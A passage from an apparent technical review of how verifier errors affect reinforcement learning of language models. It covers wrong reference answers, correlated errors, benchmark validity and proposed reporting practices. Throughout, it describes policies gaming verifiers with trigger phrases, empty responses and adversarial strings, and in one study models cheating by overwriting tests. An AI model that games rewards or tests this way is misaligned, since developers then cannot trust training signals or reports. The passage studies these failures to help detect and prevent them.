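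In most cases, the policies kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier's FPR still rose to nearly 100%. They learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once the faulty verifier accepted everything, only the training steps with the perfect verifier had any effect on the policy. A developer therefore can't judge the damage by counting how often the trigger appears.

### Wrong reference answers

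A wrong reference answer also causes systematic errors. A verifier that compares answers perfectly will reject every correct response to that question, so its FNR is 100% and J equals −FPR. The FPR is the share of wrong responses that match the wrong reference, so the harm should be greatest when the reference is a mistake that the policy often makes.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tests this case, starting from a dataset that an earlier study built by using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as references. The earlier study found that training on these references worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 8 of the 20 supposedly wrong references they examined were correct. They then checked the whole set with language models and Math-Verify and removed 16.4% of it, which left 12,769 questions.

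A policy trained on the cleaned set was 8.5 to 10.0 points less accurate on three groups of mathematics benchmarks than one trained on correct references. It also did no better than a policy rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The forward correction failed on these errors even with the true rate.

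During training, the policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make, so training gives it little push toward other answers. The loop is their interpretation of these two measurements.

J doesn't predict the results well here either. When Zhu and Kang replaced the references with random numbers, hardly any response should have matched, so J should have been close to zero and accuracy unchanged. Instead, the policy's accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

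Gupta and Joshi classify wrong references as errors that the policy can't exploit, because no phrase earns a reward across many questions. But the much higher training reward shows that the policy did benefit from them, one question at a time. A better distinction is how many questions the same trigger works on.

Annotators' ordinary mistakes have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version.

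### Errors shared within a group of responses

Responses to the same question often have the same form, so a checker that can't parse a fraction in one response will probably fail on the others. Averaging over eight responses therefore removes less noise than averaging over eight independent verdicts would.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the within-group correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite. It comes from 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B and has a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Xin converts this into an effective number of independent responses:

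n_eff = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70.

The correlation doesn't prove that errors influence each other, because questions differ in difficulty. If a checker misjudges 90% of the responses to half of the questions and 10% of the responses to the other half, the correlation over all groups will be 0.64 even if the errors are independent within each question. Xin acknowledges this and doesn't claim to refute the noise corrections' assumption that errors are independent for a given question.

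Another problem is that Xin computed the 0.53 correlation from the programs' verdicts, and people labelled only 5,556 of the 199,984 responses. Verdicts alone don't show which rejections were mistakes, so the correlation may partly measure how the policy's failures cluster on hard questions.

The correlation was close to zero for unit labels and percent signs and 0.09 for trailing whitespace, but between 0.38 and 0.69 for numbers, fractions, roots, intervals and other symbolic answers. Punctuation and whitespace caused most of the rejections in Xin's earlier audit, and such errors tend to affect only some responses in a group. These errors may be more harmful, because rejecting a whole group only removes an update, whereas rejecting some of its correct responses pushes the policy away from them. Xin did no training runs, so the effect on a policy is a conjecture.

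### Error rates that change during training

An FPR is an average over the wrong responses in a particular sample. If a verifier accepts every response that contains a trigger and a share f₀ of other wrong responses, then

FPR = t + (1 − t) f₀,

where t is the share of wrong responses that contain the trigger. With f₀ at 2%, the FPR is 3% when t is 1% and 100% when every wrong response contains the trigger. The verifier hasn't changed, but a measurement made before training no longer describes it.

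Egashira and colleagues measured this rise directly using planted errors. Huang and colleagues saw a case without planted errors when their fine-tuned verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's partway through training, and the "Thought process:" collapse was another. The evidence is weaker for verifiers that the policy isn't exploiting. Gupta and Joshi call the shift a hypothesis for verifiers with a reference answer, and support it mainly with results from a verifier without one, which rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning.

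Plesner and colleagues tracked two judges during training and found that the reward from the smaller judge rose while the policy's true score fell from 0.704 to 0.652. They measured precision and recall on each policy's own responses. Precision also falls when the policy gets worse, so a drop in precision doesn't show whether the judge's error rates changed.

The training log alone can't show whether the responses a verifier accepts are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The verdicts are identical, so the training runs follow the same course and no monitor that uses only the log can tell them apart. Average reward can also rise while accuracy falls. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses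 rises from 10% to 30%, the policy's true accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness except the verdicts. Anyone who reads a log full of "Thought process:" has more information than that, and Moya and colleagues would count reading it as an audit. They recommend checking a sample of accepted responses with a trusted source and using the results to correct training.

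### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. The planted errors support this, since Qwen lost 3.4 points when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers and 85 points when it accepted one word.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) test this more cleanly by holding the FPR constant. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication questions with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 13% before training to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64 questions, that share was 16% after training, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% when the answers differed.

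This happens because the questions share the model's parameters. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one question, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and when the verifier rejects it, the answer becomes less likely. A control model with separate parameters for each question showed almost no difference. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting level, so the increase is uncertain at that learning rate. In another test, two repairs removed the same number of verifier errors, but the resulting true accuracies differed by up to 38 points.

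The rate still matters within each kind of error. Training collapsed when "python" had a 100% chance of earning a reward but was nearly normal at 50%, and the damage from wrong references grew steadily with their number. The error rate for a particular kind of response can therefore be a good guide to how training will go, although the overall error rate is a poor one.

The claim is also partly circular, because whether an error is exploitable depends on whether the policy finds its trigger, which is often known only after training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caused a collapse in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. A useful classification has to predict the outcome before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports some success with an audit that compared degraded verifiers with an exact one before training and predicted which of four patterns a run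 would follow. One of its measures was how often a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, which an overall error rate doesn't capture.

Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge. Their distinction between random and systematic errors comes from one controlled study, by Egashira and colleagues, on one arithmetic task.

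Relying on Qwen models could exaggerate the danger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from examples that included a little cheating and then trained in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. The two that soon began to cheat were both Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

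## Whether a better benchmark score produces a better-trained model

Developers use verification benchmarks because they believe a more accurate verifier trains a better policy. Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench with the same expectation. Only a few experiments test this directly. They suggest that a very inaccurate verifier can leave a policy worse than it started, but that replacing a reasonable verifier with a much better one usually adds only a few points.

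### Five verifiers for the same policy

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five verifiers. The training questions came from DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers, and the model wrote 16 responses to each. Every ten steps, the team tested the model on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AMC23 and MinervaMath), with eight attempts at each problem.

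The table gives each verifier's benchmark scores. Half the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so J on that set is twice the accuracy minus 1. The last column combines the team's description of the results with Gupta and Joshi's interpretation.

| Verifier | VerifyBench (%) | J on VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard (%) | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.80 | 0.90 | 84.3 | Clear improvement |
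| Qwen3-4B | 92.00 | 0.84 | 72.4 | Clear improvement |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10 | 0.62 | 51.5 | Worse than before training |
| Math-Verify | 66.95 | 0.34 | 76.0 | Plotted but not discussed |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95 | 0.22 | 33.9 | Worse than before training |

The team published the training results as smoothed curves, with the raw curves in an appendix and no table of scores, so the gains are hard to compare with those in other studies.

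The results fit the belief that a better benchmark score produces a better-trained model, but they come from only five verifiers. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to differ reliably from zero, and the team did not report a coefficient. Of the four language-model verifiers, two improved the policy and two harmed it. Even if accuracy had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two that helped were the two most accurate. The team did not report repeat runs, and AMC23 has only 40 problems.

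The experiment also tested no verifier that scored between 81.10% and 92.00%, so it can't show whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (83.25%) or xVerify-3B-Ia (90.35%) would help or harm a policy. Nor does it show which of the two benchmarks better predicts training results, because both rank the four language models in the same order. Only Math-Verify moves relative to the others, from fourth on VerifyBench to second on VerifyBench-Hard.

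The two harmful verifiers are hard to explain if errors are random. In that case, theory predicts that the policy learns more slowly when J is positive and gets worse only when J is negative, but Qwen3-1.7B has a J of 0.62 on VerifyBench. Either it made far more errors on the policy's responses than on the benchmark, or its errors followed a pattern that the policy could learn. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to a strong bias in how weak verifiers assign rewards.

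Judging by the scores on VerifyBench-Hard, the bias was probably towards acceptance. The benchmark has 1,000 responses, of which 709 are wrong, and Llama-3.2-3B judged 339 of the 1,000 correctly. Even if all 339 were wrong responses that it rejected, it accepted at least 370 wrong responses, or 52% of them. By the same calculation, Qwen3-1.7B accepted at least 194, or 27%.

VerifyBench also resembles the training data more closely than most developers could expect. About 20,000 of its roughly 123,000 candidate questions came from DeepMath-103K, so its scores may predict training results less well on questions from other sources.

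#### Filtering responses for fine-tuning

Yan and colleagues ran a second test without reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to every question in the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Each verifier then filtered the responses, and the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for one pass on those the verifier accepted.

One model was trained on responses accepted by gpt-oss-20b and another on responses accepted by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 73.05% on VerifyBench. At the same number of training steps, the first model did better on all three test sets: GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

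The results of this procedure are easier to predict from a benchmark score. With 64 attempts per question, a false rejection usually removes one example among many, whereas a false acceptance puts a wrong solution into the training data. The responses are also fixed in advance, so no policy can adapt to the verifier's mistakes.

### Much better verifiers and small gains

xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify as a judge of fixed responses. On the VAR test set, Chen and colleagues measured 97.50% for xVerify-7B-I and 65.91% for Math-Verify. Yet when xVerify supplied the reward, the policy did only 0.8 points better than with Math-Verify, according to Gupta and Joshi, who do not say which policy or test set they mean.

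Most of xVerify-7B-I's 32-point lead over Math-Verify comes from questions that would not appear when training a policy on mathematics. Math-Verify got 53.76% of multiple-choice verdicts and 29.66% of classification verdicts right. On mathematics alone, Math-Verify scored 86.70% and xVerify-7B-I scored 96.44%.

Even on mathematics, accuracy exaggerates the difference between verifiers for training. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that about 43% to 44% of these responses are correct, which gives a J of about 0.70 for Math-Verify and 0.93 for xVerify-7B-I. If the policy solves half the questions and the errors are random, the GRPO signal is 0.73 of full strength with Math-Verify and 0.93 with xVerify. Math-Verify makes almost four times as many mistakes, but xVerify's signal is only about 28% stronger. In theory, the stronger signal mainly speeds up learning.

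The same caution applies to CompassVerifier, which Liu and colleagues designed to supply rewards as well as to evaluate models. On VerifyBench-Hard, CompassVerifier-32B is 11.9 points more accurate than Math-Verify, but its whole lead comes from multiple-choice and text answers. Of the 340 responses with numbers or expressions, Math-Verify judged 286 correctly and CompassVerifier-32B judged 276, although Math-Verify benefits from rejecting nearly everything. On the same answer types in the ordinary VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-32B leads 92.0% to 80.6%.

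Gupta and Joshi write that stronger verifiers such as CompassVerifier, xVerify, TinyV and the hybrid verifier by Huang and colleagues produce small training gains. They also note that the developers rarely report their verifiers' false positive rates.

#### When the answers are hard to check

Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Math-Verify, General-Verifier or gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, on one of two datasets. DeepScaleR has many numerical answers from competitions, which a program can already compare well. Their own Principia Collection has answers that are mathematical objects, such as equations and matrices. They conclude that using a strong language model as the verifier becomes very important when the answers are harder to check.

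A better verifier can help a lot in one study and little in another. If Math-Verify already judges nearly all the answers in a dataset correctly, a better verifier has few mistakes left to correct. The share of answers that the simpler checker misjudges in the developer's own data is therefore a better guide to the benefit than the gap between the two verifiers' overall scores.

The effect can be larger. Plesner and colleagues trained a policy on programming problems with language models as verifiers, and Gupta and Joshi report that the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In a related field, a judge that used checklists trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses.

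### TinyV and the rejected answers

TinyV keeps the rule-based checker and adds a small language model to review the responses it rejects. Xu and colleagues, who built TinyV, first audited 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of these, or about 87,000, were correct. Most of the mistakes came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

The false negative rate depends on how many responses the checker accepted. If it accepts a share a of all responses, makes no false acceptances, and 38.5% of its rejections are mistakes, then

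FNR = 0.385(1 − a) / [0.385(1 − a) + a].

The FNR is 20% if the checker accepts 60% of responses and 47% if it accepts 30%.

Xu and colleagues use a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the responses that the first check rejected. If the model marks an answer correct, the policy gets the reward. This second check raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by about 6%. In one comparison, it raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. Without it, the policy learned more slowly at first. The hybrid verifier by Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

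#### What a second check does to false positives

TinyV can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. It therefore can't raise the false negative rate or lower the false positive rate. If the subscript R stands for the rule-based checker and T for TinyV's verdicts on the checker's rejections, the combined rates are

FNR = FNR_R × FNR_T and FPR = FPR_R + (1 − FPR_R) × FPR_T.

The change in J is

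FNR_R × (1 − FNR_T) − (1 − FPR_R) × FPR_T.

The rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues measured rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If TinyV accepted 80% of the correct answers that this checker rejected, J would rise only as long as TinyV accepted fewer than 8.3% of the wrong ones.

The effect on the rewards also depends on how often the policy is right. The next table gives counts for 1,000 responses, assuming that TinyV accepts 80% of the wrongly rejected answers and 5% of the wrong answers. Both rates are invented because, as Gupta and Joshi note, Xu and colleagues did not report TinyV's false positive rate.

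| Questions solved (%) | Correct answers rejected by the checker | Rescued by TinyV | Wrong answers accepted by TinyV | Share of all rewards for wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 48 | 49 |
| 30 | 31 | 25 | 35 | 11 |
| 60 | 62 | 50 | 20 | 3 |

Under these assumptions, the second check does more harm than good while the policy solves few questions, but it helps later. A developer could start with the rule-based checker alone and add TinyV once the policy has improved. The gains that Xu and colleagues measured suggest that TinyV's actual false positive rate was low on their data, or that their policies already solved a fair share of the questions.

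An average rate would still give little information about exploitable errors. TinyV receives every empty response. The second-stage models in the runs by Huang and colleagues did too, and the policy learned to exploit one of those models.

### Gains that don't come from better verdicts

Policies learn to write answers that the checker can parse. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their final answer in a LaTeX box. This lowers the checker's false negative rate during training, so a better verifier has fewer errors to correct.

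A checker that requires boxed answers can distort test scores. Suppose a policy solves 40% of the test problems but boxes only 80% of its correct answers. The checker will give it a score of 32%. If training teaches the policy to box every answer, its score will rise to 40% even though it is no better at mathematics.

A language model that tolerates formatting errors gives a policy less incentive to learn the required answer format. If a strict program grades the final test, that policy may score lower than one trained with a worse verifier. The opposite bias appears when the same language model supplies the reward and grades the final test, because the policy may have learned what that model accepts. Studies should therefore report the training verifier and the final test's grader separately.

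#### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. By the figures that Gupta and Joshi report, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from accurate rewards, so the quality of the verdicts can account for only the remaining 7.7 points.

The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have offered three explanations:

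- The training algorithm may have amplified the model's habit of working through problems in code. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping.
- The model may have seen the test questions before. It could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening text, whereas Llama-3.1-8B managed only 3.8%. On a set with no leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The model may simply have been strong enough to improve under almost any reward. The researchers who propose this calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a signal, and they also found gains on models outside the Qwen family.

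Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The comparison with Llama and the fact that the gain disappeared on a newer test both suggest that leaked questions are at least part of the answer.

#### How this affects the verifier comparisons

Yan and colleagues used a Qwen model and three test sets older than the model. DeepMath-103K was filtered to keep test questions out of the training data, but this doesn't help if the starting model had already seen them. Leaked questions don't easily explain why the five runs differed, since all began with the same model. But they could raise the scores of several runs together and hide differences between the verifiers.

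The problem is more serious for small gains, such as the 0.8 points for xVerify and the 2.6 to 2.8 points for TinyV, which are much smaller than the gain from random rewards in Shao's experiment. Showing that such a gain comes from better verdicts requires a control run with random rewards, another that rewards only the format, and several runs with each verifier.

### What a benchmark would have to measure

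Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training studies. The table lists its main items, except those for rewards without a reference answer.

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and extraction settings; which answers it can handle; how much of the response it judges; its output limit; and, separately, the grader for the final test |
| Verifier errors | FPR and FNR, or J with its uncertainty, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random or systematic; probes with adversarial responses; the share of invalid responses |
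| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; accuracy in one attempt and in several; the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; controls with random and format rewards; test sets newer than the model and a check for leaked questions; results by problem and category |
| Data | Checked reference answers; published verdicts and code |

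The protocol also advises against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy. Gupta and Joshi drew these items from problems they found in earlier studies. They did not test experimentally whether the measurements predict how a training run will end.

#### Error rates on the policy's own responses

Measuring both error rates on one policy's responses takes some planning, because a random sample can contain few correct responses at the start of training and few wrong ones near the end. If the policy solves 5% of the questions at the start, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains about 50 correct ones, so a false negative rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If 90% of responses are correct near the end, the sample contains only about 100 wrong ones, so a false positive rate of 5% has a margin of error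 of about 4 points.

Labeling accepted and rejected responses separately takes less work. Both error rates follow from the share of wrong answers among the acceptances, the share of correct answers among the rejections, and the overall acceptance rate, which is already in the training log.

Researchers disagree about which error to minimise. Gupta and Joshi cite advice from Plesner and colleagues to put precision first, and advice from Rad and colleagues to maximise J instead. A developer who has both error rates can calculate either measure for any stage of training.

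#### Responses designed to fool the verifier

The ten master keys of Zhao and colleagues make a quick first test, but passing it doesn't prove that a verifier is safe. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, used a judge's output probabilities to find short strings that would change its verdict. These strings pushed the false positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is an upper bound, since a policy would not necessarily write such strings. More realistic additions to a response produced false positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on Llama judges and at most 23% on Qwen and Gemma judges.

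The same team then fine-tuned a judge on the strings they had found and used it in GRPO training. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused on two datasets. But a new search found strings that the fine-tuned judge still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Fine-tuning the judge was effective against the policy in these runs, but a stronger policy might find the strings from the second search.

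A developer who measures errors only at the start and end of training could notice such a collapse too late. In the runs by Li, Wu and Liu, the policy settled on mostly empty responses within about 170 steps. The developer could check for this much more often, with little extra work, by tracking the length of accepted responses and reading a few of them.

#### A trusted reward beside the training reward

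The training reward can rise without any real improvement in the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang in which flawed unit tests added 8.37 points to the training reward but only 0.20 to accuracy on problems outside the training set. In an inductive-logic task, the reward from a program that checked only the final labels diverged from the true reward after about 250 steps. Developers can detect this by scoring a sample of responses with a more reliable method and comparing the two rewards throughout the run.

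The trusted method should differ from the verifier as much as possible. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provided only about two independent votes, so a second language model may accept the same wrong answers as the first. In one study of writing tasks without reference answers, policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to exploit the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard. When reference answers are available, a developer can check responses with a program, a language model and some human labels, and look most closely at the responses on which they disagree.

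#### Testing skills outside the task

Testing a model only on the subject it was trained on can also miss damage elsewhere. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with a verifier whose errors depended on the answer format. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 without a correction for the errors. A comparison of verifiers that tested the trained models only on mathematics would have missed most of that harm.

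#### Checking the benchmark against training runs

Showing that a benchmark's scores predict training results would require many more verifiers than the five in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. With 20 verifiers, a correlation of about 0.44 would differ reliably from zero. They should include several between 81% and 92% accuracy, and some with similar accuracy but different kinds of error, such as a strict program and a permissive language model. Three training runs with each verifier would make 60 runs, which is expensive but possible with a 3-billion-parameter policy. A team could use the same runs to compare how well overall accuracy, J, the master-key acceptance rate and any other measure predict training results.
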